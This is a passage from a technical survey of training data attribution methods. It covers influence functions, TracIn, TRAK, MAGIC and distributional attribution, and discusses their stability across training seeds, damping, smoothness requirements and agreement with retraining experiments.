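Let x be an example's inputs, y its label (0 or 1) and p the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. The gradient of the loss is (p − y)x. Its length depends on how badly the model fits the example, but the cosine ignores length. The sign of p − y depends only on the label, because p always lies between 0 and 1. So for two examples with inputs x₁ and x₂, the gradient cosine is

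+cos(x₁, x₂) if their labels match, and −cos(x₁, x₂) if they don't.

The cosine no longer depends on the weights, so every training run gives the same score, as does an untrained model with random weights. The influence function keeps the factor p − y, so it gives almost no influence to an example that the model already fits, while the cosine treats that example like any other. In a neural network, the hidden layers make the cosine depend somewhat on the weights, but it still discards the length of each gradient.

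Comparing raw pixels would be even more stable, because it uses no model. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) used pixel similarity as a baseline for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity did about as well as TRAK at some steps, mainly early ones. But TRAK was the only method tested whose scores predicted the results of retraining at every stage of generation.

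Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested usefulness separately from stability. They added a small mark to 100 training images and gave those images the wrong label, so that the network learned to mislabel any image with the mark. A good method should give these poisoned images high scores for marked test images. With scores averaged over 20 models, every method passed this test on images of digits, including influence functions, whose scores barely agreed between runs. On letters, TracIn and the gradient cosine passed, but representer points failed, even though the top tenth of images by average score overlapped by 83% between sets of models. The test compares average scores for groups of training images, so it can work even if the scores of individual images are noisy.

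### What averaging can do

Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend expected scores, meaning scores averaged over many runs. Suppose an example's score in each run is the sum of a part that is common to all runs and a part specific to that run. Across examples, let the common part have variance C and the run-specific part variance V. The correlation between the scores from two single runs is

r = C/(C + V).

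If the run-specific parts are independent, averaging over m runs divides V by m. Two such averages, from separate sets of runs, then have a correlation of

C/(C + V/m) = mr/(1 + (m − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how much longer a test must be to be reliable. The table compares its predictions for m = 20 with the correlations that Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured on digits, between runs that differ in both initial weights and data order.

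| Method | Correlation, single runs | Predicted, 20-run averages | Measured, 20-run averages | Top-tenth overlap, single runs → averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.238 | 0.86 | 0.595 | 17% → 26% |
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 29% → 29% |
| TracIn | 0.811 | 0.99 | 0.939 | 62% → 82% |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 68% → 93% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.759 | 0.98 | 0.960 | 58% → 87% |
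| Gradient cosine | 0.929 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 62% → 89% |

Averaging works about as well as the formula predicts for methods that were already fairly stable. It does nothing for influence functions, where the part shared across runs was too small to detect. Even if the correlation of 0.008 is real, each average would need about 1,100 runs for the correlation between averages to reach 0.9. The formula assumes that the run-specific part has the same variance in every run. If a nearly singular Hessian makes the scores from one run far larger than the rest, that run dominates the average.

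TRAK has averaging across models built in. Georgiev and colleagues computed their scores from 100 models for CIFAR-10 and 50 for captioned photographs. Averaging removes noise that differs between runs, but not errors that a method repeats in every run.

### Shared starting weights and damping

Runs that start from the same weights agree more on which examples are influential. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments on digits, the top tenth of examples ranked by TracIn overlapped by 56% between runs when only the initial weights varied and by 79% when only the data order varied. For representer points, the overlap rose from 62% to 84%. The gains on letters were smaller, from 63% to 70% for TracIn and from 64% to 78% for representer points.

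There is only weak evidence that scores are stable in fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same pretrained model. Panda and colleagues' scores varied across three Llama runs that started from the same pretrained model. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, influence functions were noisier for the pretrained vision transformer than for a small network trained from fixed initial weights, but the two networks also differed in other ways.

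Agreement between runs also depends on the damping, a small number λ that the user sets. To make the Hessian H invertible, influence functions usually replace it with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse multiplies a gradient's component in a direction of curvature h by 1/(h + λ). Where the loss is almost flat, this factor is about 10,000 for λ = 0.0001 but only 100 for λ = 0.01. A small λ therefore lets directions that the data barely constrain dominate the scores. When λ is much larger than every h, the factor is nearly the same in all directions, and the influence function ranks examples in the same order as the gradient dot product. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's table for digits, the correlation between runs is 0.023 for influence functions and 0.782 for the dot product, so raising λ far enough should close most of that gap.

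More damping can also improve accuracy. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score of one version of the influence function. The score often rose to a single peak and then fell as λ grew, and the best settings differed between datasets and models. Two people can therefore get different rankings from the same trained model if they use different values of λ.

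### Evidence that influences are consistent

Some studies report much better agreement. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) found that the influence of distilled images on test images was highly correlated between runs with different seeds. Distilled images are synthetic images that pack the useful content of a large dataset into a few examples. Each one replaces many ordinary images, so its effect is probably large compared with the random variation between seeds. The result may not carry over to a single photograph in a training set of 50,000.

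*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models for tabular data trained on synthetic prediction tasks, and measured how stable the rankings of those tasks were across seeds and checkpoints. Influence functions were the most stable, scoring 0.85, followed by TracIn at 0.80 and TRAK at 0.78. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments, by contrast, influence functions were the least stable method apart from retraining. Part of the difference may come from including checkpoints, since two checkpoints of one run can resemble each other more than two separate runs do. The paper also points out that two methods can each be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks matter.

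Results are less stable in online reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, so a different seed changes the data as well as the scores. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained three models with identical settings but different seeds, and tested whether the direction or the size of a rollout's gradient could identify the rollouts behind a learned behaviour. The answer depended on the seed. Size worked for the first, direction for the second, and both for the third. Even for the second seed, direction scored 0.624 (0.5 is chance) on one set of text generated by the trained model, but 0.526 on a fresh set from the same model, which was not distinguishable from chance.

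Diffusion models offer indirect evidence that different training runs pick out the same influential examples. Georgiev and colleagues report that two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar images from the same starting noise, so the data must largely determine which image comes out. However, similar outputs don't guarantee that the same examples were influential. If a hundred training photographs of horses could each support the same generated horse, two models could draw on different ones and produce nearly the same picture.

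*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences small and large models in similar ways. If so, developers could estimate influences on a small model and apply them to a large one. That would be impossible if influences depended only on the randomness of each run. But the paper uses datamodels, which are fitted to many training runs, so their coefficients describe average influences. These averages can agree closely across model sizes even when the most influential examples differ from one run to the next.

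## Does fixing the seed make the question well defined?

If two training runs on the same data produce different models, one remedy is to fix the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. The question is then how one particular model would have turned out if only the training data had been different.

### What the seed adds to the error

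Let v(S, r) be the measurement for a model trained on the subset S with seed r, and let μ be its mean over seeds. Suppose a method predicts the measurement from S alone and arrives at p. Its error for one run is

p − v(S, r) = (p − μ) + (μ − v(S, r)).

Now square both sides and average over seeds. The cross term is 2(p − μ) times the average of μ − v(S, r), which is zero, so

average squared error = (p − μ)² + σ².

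A better method can shrink the first term, which Ilyas and Engstrom call the reducible error. The second term is the square of the seed noise, and no prediction based on the data alone can shrink it. But once r is fixed, v(S, r) has a single value for each S, so the second term is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

This requires training to be exactly repeatable, which it can be. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a language model with 163 million weights twice with the same seed, on different machines and more than a month apart. The final weights were identical to the last bit. With two other seeds, the test loss was 3.673 and 3.654 instead of 3.692.

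### Following one run backwards

The effect of removing example k from a fixed run is v(D∖k, r) − v(D, r). Measuring it for every example would still require retraining once per example. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, instead estimates all these effects from the original run.

Give each example i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss whenever it appears in a batch. A weight of 1 is normal training, and a weight of 0 takes away the example's contribution. Let sₜ be the state of training after t steps, meaning the model's own weights plus any running averages that the training program keeps. Each step has the form

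sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, gₜ), where gₜ = Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(sₜ) over the examples in batch t.

The measurement on the final model therefore depends on the data weights through a long chain of calculations, and the chain rule gives its derivative. MAGIC works through the chain from the last step to the first, starting with the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final state. At each step, it computes the gradient with respect to the data weights of that batch and adds it to the scores of the examples in the batch. It also computes the gradient with respect to the state before the step, which it uses to repeat the calculation for the previous step.

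This is unrolled differentiation. Unlike the formula with the inverse Hessian, it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. The predicted effect of removing an example is the negative of its score, and the prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members.

For example, the model with a single weight θ can start at θ = 0 and train on 2, 4, 6 and 12 in that order, with each step moving θ halfway towards one number. θ becomes 1, 2.5, 4.25 and then 8.125. If the measurement is the final θ, the score of 12 is ½(12 − 4.25) = 3.875. Every later step halves an earlier change, so 6 scores ½ × ½(6 − 2.5) = 0.875, while 4 and 2 score 0.375 and 0.125. Skipping the step for 12 lowers the final θ by 3.875, exactly its score. Skipping both 6 and 12 lowers it by 5.625, rather than the 4.75 obtained by adding their scores.

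The backward pass needs the state at every step, in reverse order, but storing every state of a large model takes too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which divides the run into segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, dividing it again in the same way until the states it needs fit in memory. After using those states, it deletes them and moves to the previous segment. For a run of T steps, storage grows only as log T, while computation grows as T log T. The rerun states match the originals only if training is deterministic, so REPLAY needs a fixed seed.

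Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) make a different tradeoff in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution. Their schedule needs computation proportional to T but storage proportional to √T.

### Accuracy and cost

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 with 1% of the data removed, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the other methods' predictions needed rescaling.

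The result held up when Quirke and colleagues wrote their own version and fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on Wikipedia text. MAGIC scored 0.983, and the best of three methods that use less compute scored 0.387. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) averaged over ten seeds of ResNet-9 and found an LDS of 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. So the decline that Ilyas and Engstrom saw at 20% can begin when much less data is removed. Chen and colleagues found no such decline when they fine-tuned a small language model on simple stories, where the scores were 0.995 and 0.996.

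The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods such as TRAK that average over several models. Even a perfect prediction of the average over seeds could get a low LDS here, because the retrained models all share one seed.

One backward pass computes the scores of all training examples for one test example. It takes as much computation as three to five training runs, far less than retraining without each example in turn. But each test example needs its own pass, so 1,000 test images would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while TRAK's computation hardly grows with the number of test examples. Chen and colleagues use fewer passes by running them on combinations of test examples and reconstructing the separate scores. With 100 passes for 500 test images, the LDS on ResNet-9 was 0.45, half of what 500 passes gave.

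### Why training has to respond smoothly

Even an exact derivative can poorly predict the effect of removing a training example. The derivative is the slope of the measurement when the example has full weight, but removing the example takes its weight from 1 to 0. If the curve between those weights is jagged, the slope at 1 is little help in predicting the value at 0. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth in the data weights, so that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in weight should then roughly double its effect.

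Standard training often fails this condition, as Jordan's experiment with a tiny change to one weight showed. Fixing the seed makes the answer for such a run definite, but no easier to predict. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training runs, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless.

They measure smoothness with three training runs: on the original data, on slightly altered data and on data altered twice as much. If training is smooth, doubling the alteration moves most of the final weights further in the same direction. For ResNet-9, smoothness depended on batch size, and it improved when they used a wider network, scaled down its final output and put batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, before the activation function instead of after it.

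Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, needs a different change. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Adding a small constant, ε_root, under the root removes the problem. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that they could train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those early steps.

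Engstrom and colleagues found that the smoothest recipes were nearly as accurate as the best ones. A more serious limitation is that a developer has to choose a smooth recipe before training. If a model was already trained with a non-smooth recipe, the developer can train a smooth counterpart and compute attributions for it, but those attributions explain the counterpart, not the original model.

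### Longer runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million weights, the full run took 30,518 steps, and the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step backward through training. Even at 0.4%, the gradient grows by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, while the largest value the usual 32-bit number format can hold is about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores weren't finite numbers.

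Capping the gradient during the backward pass made every score finite, but the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither score is distinguishable from chance. Raising ε_root didn't help either, because at 0.0001 the model no longer learned arithmetic.

Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights, trained for another 100 steps and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four such windows. In the smaller model, with 256 passages per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also mattered, and the experiment doesn't fully separate its effect from that of length. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise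 traces this kind of error in related methods to the learning rate and the length of the run, although its analysis leaves out MAGIC.

The earlier successes also came from short runs. Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 settings amount to 600 training steps, and Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 settings amount to about 290. A fixed seed makes the question well defined for a run of any length, but the evidence that MAGIC can answer it covers only short runs.

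### What counts as the same run?

In these tests, "removing" an example means setting its weight to zero. The example keeps its place in the batch, and every other example appears exactly when it did before. Deleting the example from the dataset and restarting training with the same seed will generally change the order of the others, because the program now shuffles 49,999 examples instead of 50,000. Thomas noticed a similar problem when comparing model designs. If one design draws more random numbers at the start, all later random draws differ despite the shared seed.

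Zeroing an example's weight may not remove all of its influence. Batch normalization uses averages over the whole batch, so an image with zero weight that stays in the batch would still affect how the network processes the other images. A high LDS therefore shows that MAGIC predicts the effect of zeroing weights, but not necessarily the effect of deleting the data and retraining.

The answer also depends on which seed we fix. If the one-weight model sees the same four numbers in reverse order, 12 comes first and three later steps shrink its effect. Skipping it then lowers the final θ by exactly 0.75, compared with exactly 3.875 in the original order.

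In Lee and colleagues' experiments, rankings of training passages from different seeds had rank correlations of only 0.00 to 0.08, and their top 5% overlapped about as much as chance would produce. Changing the batch size, the optimizer or ε_root gave equally low correlations. Only patterns across whole types of training data carried over between runs. Inaccurate scores don't fully explain the low agreement, since scores from such windows often predicted retraining well within their own run.

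This disagreement may not matter to someone explaining one deployed model's answer, but it makes the scores a poor basis for paying rights holders, because their shares would depend on the random order of the training data.

Choosing data for future models is a less clear case. Engstrom and colleagues used gradients through training to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, recomputing them after each change to the selection. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 41.2% with all the data to 42.5% with the selected data. Each step changes the selection of many examples at once to lower the loss on a set of questions, so the method may work even if the ranking of individual examples is unstable.

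### Averaging over seeds

Ilyas and Engstrom reply that a perfect single-model method also answers the general question, because averaging v(D∖k, r) − v(D, r) over many seeds gives δ, the change in the mean measurement. But a method can predict the average perfectly without predicting any particular run.

Smooth training makes this averaging more efficient. The two runs being compared share a seed, and if training is smooth they stay close together, so most of the seed noise cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. In standard training, the runs can drift so far apart that almost none of the noise cancels.

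The reply is correct, but the number of seeds can be large. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.08, the top of Lee and colleagues' range, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that each average needs about 100 seeds for two averages to correlate at 0.9. At three to five training runs per seed, that is 300 to 500 runs for one test example.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, fix the initial weights and estimate an example's average effect over the random choice of batches, because they consider its effect on any single run too noisy and idiosyncratic. Their method, SOURCE, avoids going back through every training step by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and curvature as constant within each.

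Consider a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction in which the loss has curvature h. The influence function multiplies an example's gradient in this direction by 1/h. SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKh))/h.

If the loss curves steeply, the exponential is close to zero and the two factors agree. If the loss is nearly flat, SOURCE's factor is close to ηK, because training can move the parameters only a limited distance in that time. With η = 0.01, K = 1,000 and h = 0.001, the influence function's factor is 1,000 while SOURCE's is about 10. Later segments shrink the result further, mostly in steeply curved directions, where later training undoes earlier changes.

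With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK), which gives a principled value for the damping that users otherwise have to choose. SOURCE was the best of the methods that need less compute in Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test. Part of its gap to MAGIC may arise because SOURCE, like TRAK, estimates an average effect, whereas MAGIC estimates the effect in one run.

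### Starting from the finished model

Two other proposals avoid the random start by asking about small changes to a model that already exists. In the first, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for a quantity that influence functions do estimate well in neural networks. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the weights at the end of training, whether or not training had converged. The PBRF gives the weights θ that minimize

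(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the new model's output on training example i is from the old model's. For common losses, minimizing this first term amounts to training on the old model's predictions instead of the true labels. The second term raises the loss on example k, with ε = 1/N for removal, and the third keeps the weights close to their old values. When ε is zero, the minimum is at θˢ by construction. The PBRF thus describes how the finished model would change if its loss on example k were pushed up while its other predictions changed as little as possible.

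Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence functions and retraining from scratch into five parts. Three arise because the two methods measure different things: influence functions start from the trained weights, damping holds the weights near them, and further training would change an unconverged model even with no example removed. The other two are true errors, from the first-order approximation and from solving the equations inexactly. The first three made up most of the gap in their experiments. The table gives the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss on MNIST under each definition of removal.

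| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 examples removed, the smaller correlations are imprecise, but the contrast with the last column is clear. The results of retraining from scratch didn't agree well with the estimates, even though retraining used the same initial weights as the original run.

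One objection is that Bae and colleagues chose a question that influence functions could answer. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, note that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective tailored to influence functions, and they propose ordinary further training instead. Their method is for people who download a model and have neither its checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. It continues training from the final weights, once with all the data and once without example k, and subtracts the first result from the second. This removes the effect of further training alone, which had confounded the tests by Basu and colleagues.

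The order of the batches is still random, so Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds, though the first 10 to 20 gave most of the benefit. A simple dot product of gradients often matched the results best at first, but the match got worse as training continued. Influence functions agreed more steadily but never as well as the best simple methods at their peak. Agreement was much lower for image and text models than for small models of tabular data. The target also depends on how long training continues, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should.

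They describe the result as the model's sensitivity to an example, rather than the example's contribution to the model. Suppose a page taught a model a fact early in training, and the fact is now firmly stored in the model's weights. A little more training without the page might leave the fact intact, so the sensitivity would be close to zero even if the model would never have learned the fact without the page. The PBRF has the same limitation, because it starts from weights that the page helped to produce.

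## What if the target is the distribution of trained models?

We can make training randomness part of the attribution target instead of fixing the seed. Each training run is then one draw from a distribution of possible models, and we ask how that distribution would change if we left a given example out of the training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this distributional training data attribution. The answer doesn't depend on any particular seed, but two distributions can differ in many ways, so we have to choose which difference to measure.

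### Three ways to measure the difference

Let X be the measurement on a model trained on the full data with a random seed, and let Y be the same measurement on a model trained without example k, also with a random seed. The distributional influence of k is

Δ(distribution of X, distribution of Y),

where Δ can be any function that compares two distributions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest three. Mean influence is the difference between the two averages, which is δ apart from its sign. Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X). Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which the values of X have to move to give the distribution of Y. If we have equally many runs with and without k, we can compute it by sorting both lists of measurements, pairing them in order, and taking the root of the average squared difference.

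Suppose half of the runs on the full data give a measurement of 4 and the other half give 6. Removing example A leaves the mean at 5 but doubles the spread. Removing B raises the measurement by 1 in every run, and removing C makes all the runs give the same measurement.

| Training data | Measurements | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 and 6 | – | – | – |
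| Without A | 3 and 7 | 0 | +3 | 1 |
| Without B | 5 and 7 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without C | 5 and 5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

B changes only the mean, while A and C change only the variance. The Wasserstein distance is the same for all three. When two distributions differ only in location and width, as they do here, the squared distance is the squared change in the mean plus the squared change in the standard deviation. The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an example helped or hurt.

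Other choices of Δ are possible. For example, Panda and colleagues base f-INE on how well a statistical test could tell two such distributions apart.

### The response of a single run

Measuring distributional influence directly would take many training runs for every example we remove. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid this by using unrolled differentiation to predict how each run on the full data would have changed without that example.

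Multiply example k's loss by 1 − u whenever it appears in a batch, so that u = 0 is normal training and u = 1 is removal. The response rₜ is the derivative of the weights θₜ with respect to u, taken at u = 0. With batches of B examples and learning rate ηₜ, an ordinary training step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ),

where the sum covers the examples in the batch. Differentiating this step gives

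rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (ηₜ/B) Σ ∇²ℓᵢ(θₜ) rₜ + (ηₜ/B) ∇ℓₖ(θₜ).

The last term appears only when k is in the batch, and it is the step that training without k would miss. The middle term describes how the other steps change an existing displacement. They shrink it where the loss curves upwards and enlarge it where the loss curves downwards. The response starts at zero because the initial weights don't depend on the data.

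If the program draws each batch independently, the pair (θₜ, rₜ) is a Markov chain, meaning that the next pair depends only on the current pair and a fresh random draw. The response rₜ alone is not a Markov chain, because its update also depends on θₜ. Treating the two as a pair is useful because there are existing theorems about where such chains settle in the long run.

At the end of training, θ + r approximates the weights that the run would have reached without k. Repeating this for many seeds gives a set of trained models and a matching set of predicted models, which we can compare with any Δ. If d is the predicted change in the measurement for a given run, the predicted change in variance is

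2 Cov(X, d) + Var(d).

So the method can detect a change in spread even when the average of d is zero. In the example above, removing A lowers the runs at 4 by 1 and raises the runs at 6 by 1. The covariance and the variance of d are both 1, so the variance changes by 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, which is the +3 in the table.

Unlike MAGIC, this method runs forward alongside training, so it needs no stored checkpoints and its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the run. But it has to keep a separate r for each example or group that might be removed, whereas MAGIC needs a separate pass for each measurement.

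### When the response becomes an influence function

The first main theorem connects this recursion to the influence function. If a run settles into a local minimum under suitable conditions, its response converges to the influence function at that minimum, plus a part in flat directions of the loss.

To see why, average the recursion over the random choice of batch. The average curvature of a batch is the Hessian H, and k appears in a fraction B/N of the batches, so the expected change in r is

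−ηₜ (H r − (1/N) ∇ℓₖ).

This is zero when H r = (1/N) ∇ℓₖ. In symbols, the theorem is

r → (1/N) H⁺ ∇ℓₖ(θ*) + r₀, with H r₀ = 0.

θ* is the minimum that this run approaches. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which divides by the curvature in curved directions and gives zero in flat ones. The first part is the influence function, including the factor of 1/N, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave out of the limit and apply later. The curvature keeps pulling r towards the balance point in curved directions, but nothing does so in flat ones, so r₀ depends on the history of the run.

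The proof relies on a learning rate that shrinks over time, so that the random differences between batches average out. The recursion then follows a smooth path on which the error in the curved directions decays. If the run instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, the response diverges.

In the model with a single weight and the four numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, the average response to removing 12 settles at (6 − 12)/4 = −1.5, exactly the influence estimate. But within a single run at a constant learning rate, the response keeps fluctuating around −1.5. If training draws one number at a time, the standard deviation of the response is about 1.5 at a learning rate of 0.5 and about 0.16 at a learning rate of 0.01.

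Unlike the usual derivation of the influence function, this theorem allows many minima and applies the formula at whichever one a training run reaches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call influence functions "secretly distributional" because shifting each trained model by its own influence function gives an approximate sample of the models trained without k.

They checked the convergence on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. Late in training, the changes predicted by the two methods for 103 test points had a correlation of about 0.9. Agreement was better with smaller learning rates, as the theory predicts. The flat directions hardly affected the measurements.

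### Shifting a cloud of models

The second theorem sets aside the path of training and assumes a formula for the distribution of the final weights, the Boltzmann distribution. Its density is proportional to

e^(−βL(θ)).

The constant β is an inverse temperature. When β is small, the weights are scattered widely, and when β is large, they concentrate where the loss L is lowest. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant of ordinary training with added random noise, has this distribution as its limit. (Bayesian posteriors have a similar form, and covariances over them offer another way to estimate influence.)

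Partly removing example k changes the loss from L to L − εℓₖ. Suppose we want to turn samples from the original distribution into samples from the new one by moving each sample θ to θ + ε r(θ). By the theorem, at low temperature and for small enough ε, no other smooth choice of r does this better than the influence function.

Write P₀ for the original distribution, Pₑ for the new one and TP₀ for the shifted samples. The theorem measures the mismatch by

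F(r, ε) = lim (1/β) KL(TP₀ ‖ Pₑ) as β → ∞,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If r equals the influence function at every lowest point of the loss and r′ does not, then F(r, ε) ≤ F(r′, ε) for all sufficiently small ε.

The choice of r affects F mainly through the average of

ε² (½ rᵀHr − ∇ℓₖᵀr)

over the lowest points of the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives H r = ∇ℓₖ, which the influence function solves.

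How small ε must be depends on which r′ we compare with, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the full removal step of 1/N is small enough. Dividing by β also hides some errors. If removal made the models scatter more widely around the same minimum, the resulting mismatch would stay finite as β grew, so it would add nothing to F. The theorem therefore justifies the shift in location but not a predicted change in the scatter around each minimum.

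### Which assumptions fail

The first theorem needs stronger conditions than ordinary training provides.

| Assumption | Ordinary training |
|---|---|
| The learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/t | Runs are finite, and many keep the learning rate constant for most of their length |
| The weights converge to a local minimum | Developers usually stop before convergence |
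| The curvature is bounded, and the weights and response stay bounded | The response can grow with every step |
| All nonzero curvatures stay above a fixed positive value | Many directions are almost flat without being exactly flat |
| Training uses plain gradient steps and independent batches | Most programs shuffle the data and use momentum or Adam |

The growth of the response is the most serious of these problems. The gradient that overflowed in Lee and colleagues' full run is a product of the same kind of matrices that appear in the recursion for r. A finite run can't contradict an assumption about the infinite limit, but this one was clearly far from the behaviour the theorem describes.

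Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions. They trained their main Concrete and MNIST networks for 580 and 1,560 steps, using momentum and a learning rate of 0.03 after a short warm-up, and they mention no later decay. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two methods agree in such runs, so support for using it there has to come from the experiments.

Even when every assumption holds, the first theorem compares one estimate with another and doesn't show that either predicts the result of retraining. Suppose training can end in either of two minima, and the model labels a blurred photograph as a cat in the first and a dog in the second. If removing an example raises the share of runs that reach the first minimum from 50% to 60% without moving either minimum, the distribution of answers changes, but the influence function predicts no change.

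The second theorem rules out this kind of case by assuming that the removed example has the same loss at every lowest point. Without that assumption, removing the example would favour the lowest points that fit it badly.

### Do the predictions match retraining?

The simplest demonstration uses an artificial regression task with one input variable. Removing a point labelled x₃₀ moved the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other point. But x₃₁ was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. Removing it shifted the mean only modestly. Its main effect was to make the retrained models' predictions vary much more, which averages alone don't show.

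On UCI Concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 networks with different seeds, removed a random 10% of the training data and retrained. Unrolled differentiation predicted a distribution that was closer to that of the retrained models than the original distribution was, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, they used influence functions to look for training images whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement without changing its mean much. Retraining without those images reduced the variance as predicted.

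Their leave-one-out check supports the reply that such effects are noisy rather than broken. They trained networks on the Concrete dataset with 500 seeds, then removed four examples one at a time and retrained with 500 seeds for each. For individual models, predictions from unrolled differentiation had almost no correlation with the retrained results. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 0.9. The retrained models used different seeds from the originals, so the agreement didn't depend on matching runs.

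This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only four removals and one test input. If the correlation is taken over four points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation of 0.9 or more 5% of the time. And 500 independent runs per arm are enough to reliably detect only shifts of about 0.18σ or more, so the check probably can't detect the much smaller effects of typical examples in a large training set.

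The most practical test was data pruning, or removing harmful examples to improve the model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on all of CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove. In the fixed-seed version, they chose the images for each model from its own scores and retrained that model with its original seed. In the distributional version, they averaged the scores over the ten models and removed the same 5,000 images for all of them. Both versions improved test accuracy over training on the full dataset, but the shared list gave the larger average gain.

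They argue that if influence functions predicted single runs perfectly, the separate lists should have done at least as well as the shared one. The result suggests that influence functions are better at predicting an average effect than the effect in one run. However, averaging can improve any noisy score, whether or not the theorems apply. The shared list used only mean influence, so the experiment does not test whether variance or Wasserstein influence helps with pruning.

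A further demonstration used five image-generating diffusion models trained on a collection of artworks. Mean influence, Wasserstein influence and the scores from a single seed each picked out different training images. The models were not retrained without those images, so we can't tell which selection was the most accurate.

### Scoring predicted distributions

When averaged over seeds, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well a method ranks random subsets of the data by their effect on the mean. The distributional LDS replaces the effect on the mean with any other form of distributional influence. For each random subset, one trains many models on it and computes the actual Δ between their measurements and those of the full-data models, then computes the predicted Δ from the shifted full-data models. The score is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted values of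 Δ across subsets.

In their benchmark, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 20 subsets, each with 10% of the data removed. They trained 50 models on each subset and 50 on the full data, or 1,050 models per setting. They also used the retrained models to rank the subsets under different choices of Δ, and compared the rankings. The footrule distance in the table is the total number of places by which the subsets move between two rankings. For 20 subsets, its maximum is 200, and it averages 133 between two random rankings.

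| Compared with the size of the mean shift | Setting | Overlap of top tenth | Footrule distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | Concrete | 47% | 27.4 |
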